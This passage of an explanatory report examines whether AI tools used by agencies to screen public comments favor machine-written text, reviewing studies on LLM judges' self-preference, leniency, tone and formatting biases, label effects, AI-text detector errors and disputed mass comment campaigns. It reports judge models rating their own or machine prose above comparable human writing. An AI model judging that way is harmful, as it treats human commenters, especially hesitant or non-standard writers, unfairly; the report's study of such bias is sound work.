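Li and colleagues also had a model polish human papers a paragraph at a time, changing the phrasing but not the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. That gain of 0.25 is nearly as large as the 0.28 difference between machine and human papers, so phrasing could account for much of the preference. Some of the gain may be deserved, since polishing can make a paper easier to follow. The gain is small on a 10-point scale, but many papers scored close to the passing mark. A tool that labels comments "substantive"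 also applies a threshold, and a small shift in how it rates comments would mostly affect those near the threshold.

In the same data, human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts used more negative words, as papers about bias, risks or limitations tend to do. Machine-written papers on similar subjects kept a positive tone and did not lose points. This is only a correlation, and the critical papers may have differed in other ways. But the pattern is worth testing on dockets, because most comments that an agency has to answer criticize its proposal, and a model that marks down criticism would do harm whether a person or a machine wrote the comment.

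Real conference reviews gave different results from the simulation. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts people had written with AI help. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looks like favoritism toward AI-assisted papers.

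Most of the extra leniency that AI-assisted reviews showed toward AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers that had received both AI-assisted and unassisted reviews, it fell to about 0.10 points, which could be chance (p = 0.058). AI-assisted reviews were lenient toward all weak papers, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest. GPT-4o, writing reviews alone, gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. It appeared to favor AI-assisted papers across all ICLR submissions, but not among accepted papers at any of the three conferences.

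Sharma and colleagues conclude that the reviews were lenient rather than biased toward AI. The data can't rule out a modest bias, because each quality group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, and one analysis still found extra generosity toward AI-assisted papers of middling quality. Most of the reviews also came from people who could overrule the model. Leniency could also explain part of what Li and colleagues found, because a reviewer that can't recognize weak papers will overrate weak machine-written ones even if it doesn't favor machine writing.

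The two explanations call for different remedies. If an agency's tool marks nearly everything "substantive", the agency needs a stricter tool, and might then find no preference for machine-written text.

### Results from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the product experiment with models released in 2026 and a large group of human judges. The closest substitute is *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), which used 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. People and one open-weight judge model rated every story on 11 qualities without knowing who had written it.

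People rated the machine stories slightly higher than the human ones on authenticity and elaboration, with no reliable difference on the other nine measures. The judge rated the machine stories higher on all 11. On novelty, for example, people rated the machine stories 0.15 points higher on a 5-point scale, while the judge rated them 0.70 higher. The judge also gave every machine story full marks for creativity, whichever model had written it. These results suggest that AI-to-AI bias extends to text from newer models, but the study used only one judge, so it can't show how common the bias is among newer judges.

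Some of the preference for machine-written text may come from its formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether model judges favor text in Markdown, a simple markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type. On 30 pairs, a small sample, four of the five judges chose the Markdown version 17 to 40 points more often than people did. A preference for headings and bullets would help any commenter who uses them, whether or not they wrote the comment with a model.

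*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest models can often tell from a single unlabeled passage whether a person or a model wrote it. The judges in the older experiments may have reacted only to style, but a judge that recognizes the author could also apply any attitude it has toward AI writing, as it does when a label identifies the author. Labels have raised scores for machine text in some experiments and lowered them in others, so the older figures could be too low or too high for current models.

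### Telling bias from better writing

A model may score machine-written text much higher than human text without being biased toward it. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a GPT-based grader marked 20 essays that GPT-4.1 had written for Estonia's school-leaving exam. It gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points, and gave students' essays an average of 18.2. GPT-4.1 may well write better than most students under exam conditions. Human examiners would have to mark the same 20 essays to show how much of the gap, if any, reflects bias.

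Experts sometimes find that AI has improved the writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers rated applicants' essays, about half of which were probably written by AI. Their ratings were used to calibrate an automatic quality score, which rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially for international applicants. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, annotators checked 174 faults that a model had tried to fix in machine-written papers and found improvement in 81. If an agency treated every advantage of AI-assisted comments as bias, it would penalize some people whose comments were simply clearer.

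Bias and better writing lead to different predictions, and researchers can test them in three ways:

- They can check whether qualified readers who don't know the authorship share the judge's preference. The product and story results fail this test, and the abstracts pass it in part.
- They can give the judge machine text that is plainly worse. A judge of quality should reject it. The small judges that preferred summaries by a 1-billion-parameter model probably fail, though nobody checked those summaries independently.
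- They can keep the content fixed and change one feature of the style at a time. This shows what the judge is responding to, and people can then decide whether that feature ought to count.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took the last approach with recent models. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers in several styles while keeping the scientific content and length the same. One pair of versions differed in how confident they sounded, and another in whether the English resembled a native speaker's. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed each version separately.

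Confident wording clearly raised scores from all six reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. The effect was weakest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored the confident version higher for 36% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 27%. Whether the English was native or non-native made no reliable difference to any reviewer's scores, but both versions were grammatical, so this result may not apply to letters with frequent errors.

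Tone evidently affected the scores more than machine rewriting did. Claude wrote all of these versions, yet all six reviewers scored the cautious ones lower than the untouched originals, and only two scored the confident ones reliably higher. A simple preference for machine prose should have raised the scores of both. The comparison is imperfect because more than half of the sentences stayed the same, some authors had probably used AI already, and the cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals.

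A docket could show the same effect. The owner of a small firm might write, "I could be wrong, but I don't think your estimate includes new seals for our tanks." A model asked to improve the letter might produce, "The agency's estimate omits the cost of replacing tank seals." Both sentences give the agency the same reason to check its figures. A reviewer that rewards confidence would rank the second one higher, even if a person had rewritten it. Such a reviewer would be biased against hesitant writers, most of whom may be people writing without help.

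Researchers could separate the two possibilities by adding a third version of each letter, edited by a skilled person to make the same points as clearly and firmly as the machine version. If the tool rated the two edited versions alike, the editing would explain the preference. If it still preferred the machine version, something else about machine prose would be responsible. None of the experiments on products, summaries, papers or stories included such a version.

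## Whether models prefer their own text, and why

If an agency's comment tool runs on Model A, a commenter who writes with Model A might do better than one who writes with a rival company's model. Early experiments suggested that models favor their own text, perhaps because they recognize it or because they prefer wording they find predictable. In later, stricter comparisons, much of the effect disappeared, and for some models it reversed. Several current models still rank their own answers much higher than other judges do. The size and direction of the effect vary with the model and the task, and none of the experiments used public comments.

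### Two explanations from 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favor their own text because they recognize it. In their account, a model's texts resemble one another because it has habits of wording and structure, and when it judges one of them, it detects the resemblance and rates the text higher than the content deserves. "Recognition" here means only that the model can pick out its own text when asked, which doesn't imply self-awareness.

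GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized news articles from two collections that included human summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with another one and said, separately, which was better and which it had written. All three favored their own summaries. GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time across comparisons with summaries by people and the other two models, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones.

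To test whether recognition caused the preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or vowel counts, showed the same relationship between recognition accuracy and preference.

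The linear correlation between self-recognition and self-preference is weaker evidence of a causal link than it looks, because training also made the models more confident whenever they chose between two summaries. A model that already leaned toward its own summary, both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which was better, would then score higher on both questions even if recognition had nothing to do with the preference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

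All three models were worse at recognizing their own summaries when they saw a single summary instead of a pair. Only GPT-4 still did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely labeled a summary as its own, even when it had written it. This result matters more for comment tools than the result for pairs, because many of these tools label one comment at a time.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered an explanation that doesn't require recognition. It depends on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. As a model reads, it gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity combines those probabilities:

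perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of words (more precisely, word pieces), and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i. The perplexity would be 5 if every word had a probability of 1 in 5, and 50 if every word had a probability of 1 in 50. A model writes by choosing words that it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity when the same model scores it. If low perplexity raises a judge's ratings, the judge will favor its own text even without recognizing the text as its own.

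Wataoka and colleagues used a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers to the same question. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Some of it may not be bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in about seven of every eight of these comparisons, and the few it lost probably included many close calls and some human mistakes.

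They then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six judges in this test responded to low perplexity more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, as the perplexity explanation predicts.

GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference, wasn't in this test because the researchers couldn't get its perplexity values. One of the four judges that fit the prediction was also harder on its own answers than on other models', so perplexity can't be the only influence. In another test, newer Llama models also reacted to perplexity more than people did.

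If a model prefers its own text because it recognizes that text as its own, only commenters who use the agency's model benefit. But if the cause is low perplexity, meaning the wording is predictable to the model, anyone who writes predictably could benefit, including a user of a rival model or a lawyer who writes in stock phrases. Letters with unusual vocabulary or grammar could be rated lower. Perplexity could therefore contribute to AI-to-AI bias and family preference as well as self-preference.

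### What stricter tests left

Chen and colleagues showed that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are right, but also tend to favor their own answers when they are wrong. Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' preference for their own wrong answers with their preference for other models' equally bad answers, across 16 models and 37,448 pairs. With this comparison, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or tended to disfavor its own answers.

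Some of the results are below. The last column subtracts the judge's support for other models' equally bad answers, in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Cases | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54% | +20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 50 | 62% | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 58 | 65% | +23 |
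| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 50 | 21% | −4 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 59 | 49% | −18 |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries | 114 | 47% | −22 |

Llama 3.3 favored its own wrong answers on knowledge questions but not in mathematics, so a measurement of self-preference on one task may not apply to another. The test on news summaries repeated an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own worse summaries less than those of other models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they favored whatever they recognized as their own. But GPT-5 judged which summaries were worse, so any preferences it shares with those two models could have affected the result.

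These tests measure the own-model premium. The comparison answers also came from models, so a judge that favored all machine text could show no premium. Żatuchin's results fit this pattern, with an estimated premium of about 2 points in data where the judges strongly favored machine text.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that some judges favor their own answers and others favor other models' answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times.

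LongCat Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of its pairs. To get a baseline, Yang and colleagues had it compare pairs of other models' answers, with one answer in each pair designated beforehand as the target. It chose the target 43% of the time, so its self-preference was 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of 23 points against its own text. In all, eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

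This baseline doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference all the judges share. It accounts for how often a judge follows the order of the answers, but not for how much the other judges favored LongCat's answers. If every judge favored LongCat's style, LongCat would appear to prefer itself. Claude's figure could similarly be negative because every judge favored its answers less than their quality scores suggest. Those scores are also approximate. On 1,000 answers selected to be hard to tell apart, human experts and the automatic method agreed about whether two answers were equally good 79.8% of the time.

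### Current models judging one another

The strongest evidence that current models prefer their own text comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions submitted by US physicians. The models then ranked all the answers to each question without being told who wrote them. The researchers measured self-preference by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. A well-written answer should rank well with every judge, so this comparison separates self-preference from the answer's general appeal.

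Each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest difference, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B showed the smallest, at 0.32 places. Its answers usually came near the bottom, so a count of how often it chose its own answers would have missed the preference. Removing the scoring criteria left the average difference almost the same, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. In simulated consultations with patients, the average difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

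Scores and ranks could give opposite results on whether a model favored its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a 5-point scale. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answer a low score but gives the competing answers even lower ones. An agency that looked only at raw scores might conclude that such a model was hard on its own writing.

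The medical result may still reflect more than writing style. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so some of the preference could be warranted. The answers also contain recommendations, and a model that suggested a treatment when writing will probably approve of it when judging. Holding the answer fixed controls for its general appeal but not for this agreement between writer and judge.

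Popov also adjusted for each text's general appeal. Gemini 4 Argon favored its own family's text on all 30 writing assignments and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 29, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's text down on 25. The table compares one judge per vendor from each experiment. The units differ, so only the signs are comparable.

| Vendor | Yang and colleagues (percentage points) | Ansari and colleagues (places out of 8) | Popov (points out of 10) |
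|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not among the 20 judges | GPT-5.6 Sol: +2.94 | GPT-6.1 Sol: +0.34 |
| Google | Gemma 3 12B: +18 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: +0.68 | Gemini 4 Argon: +0.55 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: −23 | Claude Sonnet 5: +0.65 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: −0.28 |

The Anthropic models preferred their own text in one experiment but preferred other text in another. The model version, task and measure also differed between experiments, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal. An agency can't safely assume that a finding about one version of a model applies to the next.

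Chae and colleagues removed prose from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over. The models then rated all 300 sets without labels. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a 7-point scale, but most other judges also rated its sets highly.

Across all ten judges, self-preference averaged 0.18 points after adjusting for set quality and judge leniency. Two judges had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores, so they could barely distinguish the sets. Without those two judges, the average was 0.003 points. In this task, a typical model's agreement with its own earlier choices was evidently not enough to make it favor them.

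Chae and colleagues go too far when they also count this result against the perplexity explanation, on the grounds that each model had recognizable habits in what it chose. Every set used sentences from the same list, so no model had written wording that was especially predictable to itself. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how judges react to familiar prose.

### Families and shared training

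A judge may also favor text by other models from its own company or family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it can't show whether the preference extends to the company's other model. In Awuni and colleagues' study, no judge scored its own answers, so the family preference they found for Qwen and Yi isn't mixed with self-preference.

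Detailed criteria may not remove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) in which judges checked answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. Self-preference persisted even when the criteria were fully objective. Awuni and colleagues cite the same work as evidence of family preference. This suggests that an agency couldn't guarantee a neutral reading by replacing the question "Is this comment substantive?" with a checklist.

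Models from one company may share training data and methods, and so develop similar habits of style and judgment. Models from different companies can also come to share habits, because developers often train a new model partly on text written by an existing one. The new model may pick up some of the older model's habits, and the older model may then favor its text when acting as a judge. Researchers call this preference leakage, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists it with self-recognition among the factors researchers have linked to self-preference. If preference leakage affected comment tools, a commenter could benefit from using a model that had learned from the agency's model, even one sold by a different company.

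### The hiring experiment

Job applicants, like commenters, may write with the same model that screens their text. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Each model read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary from the rest. A judge then saw only the original and new summaries and chose the stronger one.

In the latest version of the paper, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82% against human summaries, after adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features. Self-preference here is the share of times the judge picks its own summary minus the share of times it picks the human one, so 82% means it picks its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The three models checked against human raters also kept choosing their own summaries when the raters thought the human ones were better.

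Xu and colleagues estimated the 23% to 60% advantage in shortlisting by simulating hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool had two résumés from each of five applicants, one with a human-written summary and one with a machine-written summary, and the judge chose four of the ten for interview. The gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting. No employer took part, and real applicants would also differ in their qualifications, which could make the summary matter less.

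The human comparison mixes AI-to-AI bias with self-preference. The human and model summaries could also mention different facts, because the model wrote from the full résumé without seeing the human version. In a second test, the models revised the human summaries, which is closer to how many commenters might use models. The preference for machine text weakened but still exceeded 90% for some judges.

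Xu and colleagues also had three models choose between their own summaries and one another's. The table converts the reported gaps, which are not adjusted for quality, into shares of choices.

| Summaries compared | Share choosing the first, when its writer judges | Share choosing the first, when its rival judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o | 64% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.3 | 85% | 53% |
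| GPT-4o against Llama 3.3 | 73% | 49% |

DeepSeek chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's even more often, so this result is weak evidence of self-preference. The other two rows are less clear. DeepSeek and GPT-4o strongly preferred their own summaries to Llama's, while Llama chose each side about half the time. This could reflect self-preference by DeepSeek and GPT-4o, but Llama may also have been a less discriminating judge.

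After adjustment for measurable features of the text, DeepSeek's preference for its own summaries fell to 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's. GPT-4o did not strongly prefer its own summaries to Llama's, and it still favored DeepSeek's. When human ratings were used as the measure of quality, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant. However, only three people rated each comparison, and one estimate of 13 points had an uncertainty range of −22 to 47. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that these judges preferred machine summaries to human ones, but much weaker evidence that applicants had to use the employer's own model to benefit.

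### What changes when the judge is told the author

Labels can create a self-preference where none existed. In the labeled version of the story-element experiment, Chae and colleagues compared each judge's ratings with the ones it had given without labels. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for a set labeled as their own and lowered them for one labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for sets labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for sets labeled as another model's.

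A repeat of the test used 90 machine-written research proposals, scored out of 10. Compared with a label crediting another model, the label "your own" raised overall scores by about 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Popov found that all three judges scored the same machine-written text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower out of 10 when its filename credited an AI model than when it credited a person. Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's text 0.16 points higher when the filename credited Gemini rather than a rival, but this difference barely affected the other two judges' scores.

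The way the judge receives the file may also matter. In a small follow-up with one exam answer, Popov found that crediting the answer to Claude raised the average score Claude gave it from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt. When Claude opened the answer as an uploaded file, in a different software setup, the same credit lowered the average score from 4.77 to 4.49.

Model judges prefer their own text even when the author's name is hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so most of the preference must have come from the answers themselves. Panickssery and colleagues saw a larger effect from labels in 2024. Swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of two collections of news summaries, but made no clear difference on the other.

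### What could affect an unlabeled comment

Suppose an agency's Model A receives a letter about the solvent limit with no author's name, revealing filename or statement about AI use. Any preference must then come from the letter's text. A label effect could occur only if the text contained a clue to its source, such as a leftover chatbot phrase.

Model A might recognize the letter as its own, but there is little evidence that it would. The models that Panickssery and colleagues tested were much worse at recognizing their own text when they saw one text at a time, and a commenter's edits would probably make recognition harder still. The strongest current models can often tell machine text from human text in a single passage, but telling their own text from another model's is a different task. Recognizing its own text also wouldn't by itself make a judge rate that text higher.

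Predictable wording is a more plausible cause, since it doesn't require the judge to recognize its own text and could affect its rating of a comment read alone. It would also explain why judges often favor other models' text as much as their own. But the direct evidence comes from older, mostly small models. A researcher could test a newer model by comparing its ratings of letters that make the same points but differ in perplexity, if the vendor makes the word probabilities available.

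A judge's uncertainty could also look like self-preference. If Model A can't assess the importance of a technical objection, it may rely on surface features such as length. In the medical experiment, Ansari and colleagues found that answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places better, whoever wrote them. If Model A tended to write longer letters than its rivals, its users would benefit even if the judge did not favor its own text as such.

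The hardest cause to detect may be that the judging model would have made the same points as the text. If Model A chose the objections in an owner's letter, the agency's copy of Model A is likely to rate them as important. A model from the same family, or one trained on Model A's text, might produce many of the same objections. They may leave out the price of replacing sealed tanks at one small plant, which the owner knows but the model has no information about.

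## How many comments are machine-written and how they differ

Nobody knows what share of federal comments people write with AI. Researchers have run AI-text detectors over a few dockets and flagged between about 1% and 30% of the comments. In the best-known mass campaign, it's still unclear whether AI wrote the letters. Researchers have better evidence on how machine-written comments differ from human ones. When models choose their own arguments, they make more procedural points than people do, draw less on experience and rarely oppose a proposal outright.

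### Counts from a few dockets

The lowest figure comes from comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and satellite services. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check every comment from two FCC proceedings. Pangram classed 131 of the 144 comments as fully human, two as fully AI-generated and 11 as something in between. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations. AI flooding is more likely in proceedings that attract mass campaigns, and neither of these did.

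The highest figure comes from Originality.ai, which sells a competing detector. Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, reports that the company's tool flagged 215 of 707 comments in an Education Department docket on student aid. The analysis left out 417 comments of under 100 words. If people wrote all of those, the share for the whole docket would be 19%. Lambert gives no error rate for text of this kind, and the company benefits from a high number, so the figure is a reason to examine the docket but does not establish how many of its comments were machine-written. Lambert also concludes that AI-written comments concentrated on the most important topics, because 84% of the flagged comments mentioned eligibility. That conclusion is unsupported because Lambert does not give the same percentage for the unflagged comments.

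Neither result can be generalized to all federal comments. Marcum and Paine found that a few dockets draw very large numbers of comments, so one AI-written campaign could greatly raise the national share of AI-written comments without changing the typical docket.

In 2023 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed a rule on digital-asset transactions that drew 44,821 published comments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, confirmed in a 2026 report that some of the commenters had reported using AI. Others complained that people were "spamming" the agency with AI-written letters. The IRS can't say how many AI-written letters it received, because in January 2026 it still had no means of identifying them. Its officials told GAO that these letters make more work than form letters, because software can group letters that repeat the same words, but a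 chatbot words the same point differently for each person.

### Campaigns with disputed authorship

Press reports suggest much larger numbers. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a June Bloomberg report that energy projects and environmental rules had drawn high volumes of comments, often produced with the help of automation and AI. Some agencies were considering systems to screen these out.

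The best-known case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles. In June 2025 it considered rules to shift buyers from gas heaters to electric ones. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, and its board rejected them 7 to 5. Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though clients were using the company's AI tool in others. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district did not firmly conclude that AI had written the emails.

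It is also unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to the emails. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura) reports that the district contacted 172 of them, and that three of the five who replied knew nothing about the emails. A Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), accurately describes this as a majority of respondents, but that majority is only three people.

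A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people disowned emails sent in their names through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that regulators there later recommended delaying the rules in question.

Most of the clues that raised suspicion in these campaigns came from outside the prose. Several of the South Coast emails came from one address under different names, and one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) describes a county commissioner who became suspicious of a pipeline campaign after seeing a sender's lewd email address.

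These cases are evidence of organized campaigns, and probably of impersonation, at state and local bodies. Impersonation doesn't require AI. The FCC received more than 20 million comments on net neutrality in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and Marcum and Paine attribute most of them to a bot-farm scheme. If a consultant writes one letter and a company sends it under 20,000 names, the agency has a serious problem, but a judge model's bias toward machine-written prose would not make it worse, because a person wrote the letter.

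### How detectors work and where they fail

A detector such as Pangram is itself a machine-learning model, trained on human and machine texts to learn which patterns of wording are more common in one than in the other. It then gives a new text a score, which is an estimate based on style. It can mistakenly flag human text or miss machine text.

Old web pages give a rough idea of how often human text gets flagged. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* used a free version of Pangram to check a large sample of web pages. Pangram flagged 9% of the pages collected in June 2026. Of the pages collected in 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, it flagged between 0.2% and 1.1%, depending on whether they were .gov, .edu, .org or .com pages. Nearly all of those early flags must be mistakes, though older text generators may have produced some of the pages.

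If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written FCC comments, it would flag one or two in a set of 144. It classed two as fully AI-generated. The FCC result is therefore consistent with no fully machine-written comments, or with a few that Pangram missed.

When AI-written comments are rare, a larger share of the comments a detector flags are human-written. For example, a detector might catch 90% of machine-written comments and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. In a docket of 10,000 comments, 100 of them machine-written, it would flag 90 machine-written comments and 99 human ones, so more than half of the flagged comments would come from people. If 3,000 were machine-written, it would flag 2,700 of them and only 70 human ones. The detector could therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many comments are machine-written in a docket full of AI-written letters, but treat many people unfairly in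 an ordinary one.

Even closely related detectors often disagree about which texts are machine-written. Pew Research Center ran two Pangram models on 62,370 pages, and they agreed on 96%, but they would agree on about 90% by chance because both class most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. Together, the agreement rate and kappa imply that about half of the pages flagged by at least one model were not flagged by the other. Pew warns against treating a verdict on a single page as definitive and uses the detector to follow trends across many pages.

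Edited text is even harder to classify, because it may be neither wholly human nor wholly machine-written. Pangram divides a long document into overlapping passages and scores each one. In the FCC's satellite proceeding, it gave a filing by the company Embratel TVSAT an overall score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first seven passages, which covered the company's background and its views on foreign ownership and bonds, scored 0.04 or less. Seven of the last ten scored above 0.5, and a numbered list of proposals reached 0.79. Most likely, lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used a model for the routine parts. But numbered proposals in standard legal language might resemble machine text even when a person writes them.

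Detectors have less text to analyze in shorter comments, and a commenter may have used a model only to correct grammar or translate a draft. An agency would have to decide how much help makes a comment "AI-written" before any detector could count such comments. SB 1159, a California bill introduced in February 2026, would let public bodies ignore AI-generated feedback, according to Planning Magazine. It specifies that a "member of the public" does not include an AI system, but that definition does not settle how to treat a person who wrote with one.

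### Commenters' words in final rules

The content and wording of comments matter because agencies sometimes copy that wording into law. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They grouped near-identical comments and used language models to extract each distinct claim, link it to the part of the proposal it concerned, and find the agency's response and any resulting change.

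When an agency modified a provision, it directly adopted wording from 10.8% of the comments linked to it and took up the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For provisions that the agency added after the comment period, the figures were 26% and 32%. People who checked a sample without seeing the model's verdicts confirmed 80% of its direct-adoption labels, so the true rates of copying may be somewhat lower. The figures also exclude comments on provisions that the agency didn't change. Those provisions made up about half of the proposed provisions that Spangher and colleagues could compare with a final rule.

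A commenter who asks a model for replacement language may therefore see the model's sentence in a federal regulation. The adoption figures don't show how often this has happened, because Spangher and colleagues did not separate AI-written comments from the rest.

### What models argue when they choose the points

Spangher and colleagues also tested what comments models would write unaided. They gave five models the proposals from 558 dockets and asked how each rule should change. Another model then compared the claims in the answers with those that commenters had made. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a real one. The models imitated form much better, with 65% to 82% of their writing styles and ways of framing an argument matching something in a real comment.

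A claim that nobody else made may be right, and could even be the most useful one in the docket. But the kinds of claims also differed greatly. The table compares GPT-5 mini with real commenters.

| Share of claims | Real commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural arguments | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Normative arguments (about what is right or fair) | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Arguments from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
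| Recommendations to modify the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Outright opposition | 30.4% | 5.1% |

Part of the difference in the last two rows probably comes from what commenters ask the model to write. Someone who asks how a rule should change is inviting amendments, and someone who asked for a letter opposing the rule would presumably get one. The request is a weaker explanation for the shortage of personal experience. Unless the commenter supplies that experience, the model can only leave it out or invent it.

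The models also commented on 78% to 99% of the provisions in a docket, while people commented on 46% and concentrated on a few of those. People usually write because one part of a rule affects them, whereas a model working from the whole proposal tends to comment on every part.

Spangher and colleagues measured how often models agreed with different kinds of real commenters when both addressed the same point. GPT-5 mini agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and with labor unions 48% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 47% and 26%. Most models agreed most with government commenters and least with unions, but GPT-5 agreed most with industry, at 68%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B agreed least with expert organizations. Commenters picked at random agreed with others in their docket 75% of the time overall, more often than any of the models did.

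The gap with labor seems to come partly from the subjects the models write about. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. The unions' positions were also unpopular with other commenters, but the models' comments agreed with the unions even less than those commenters did. Telling a model to write as a labor advocate did not remove the gap.

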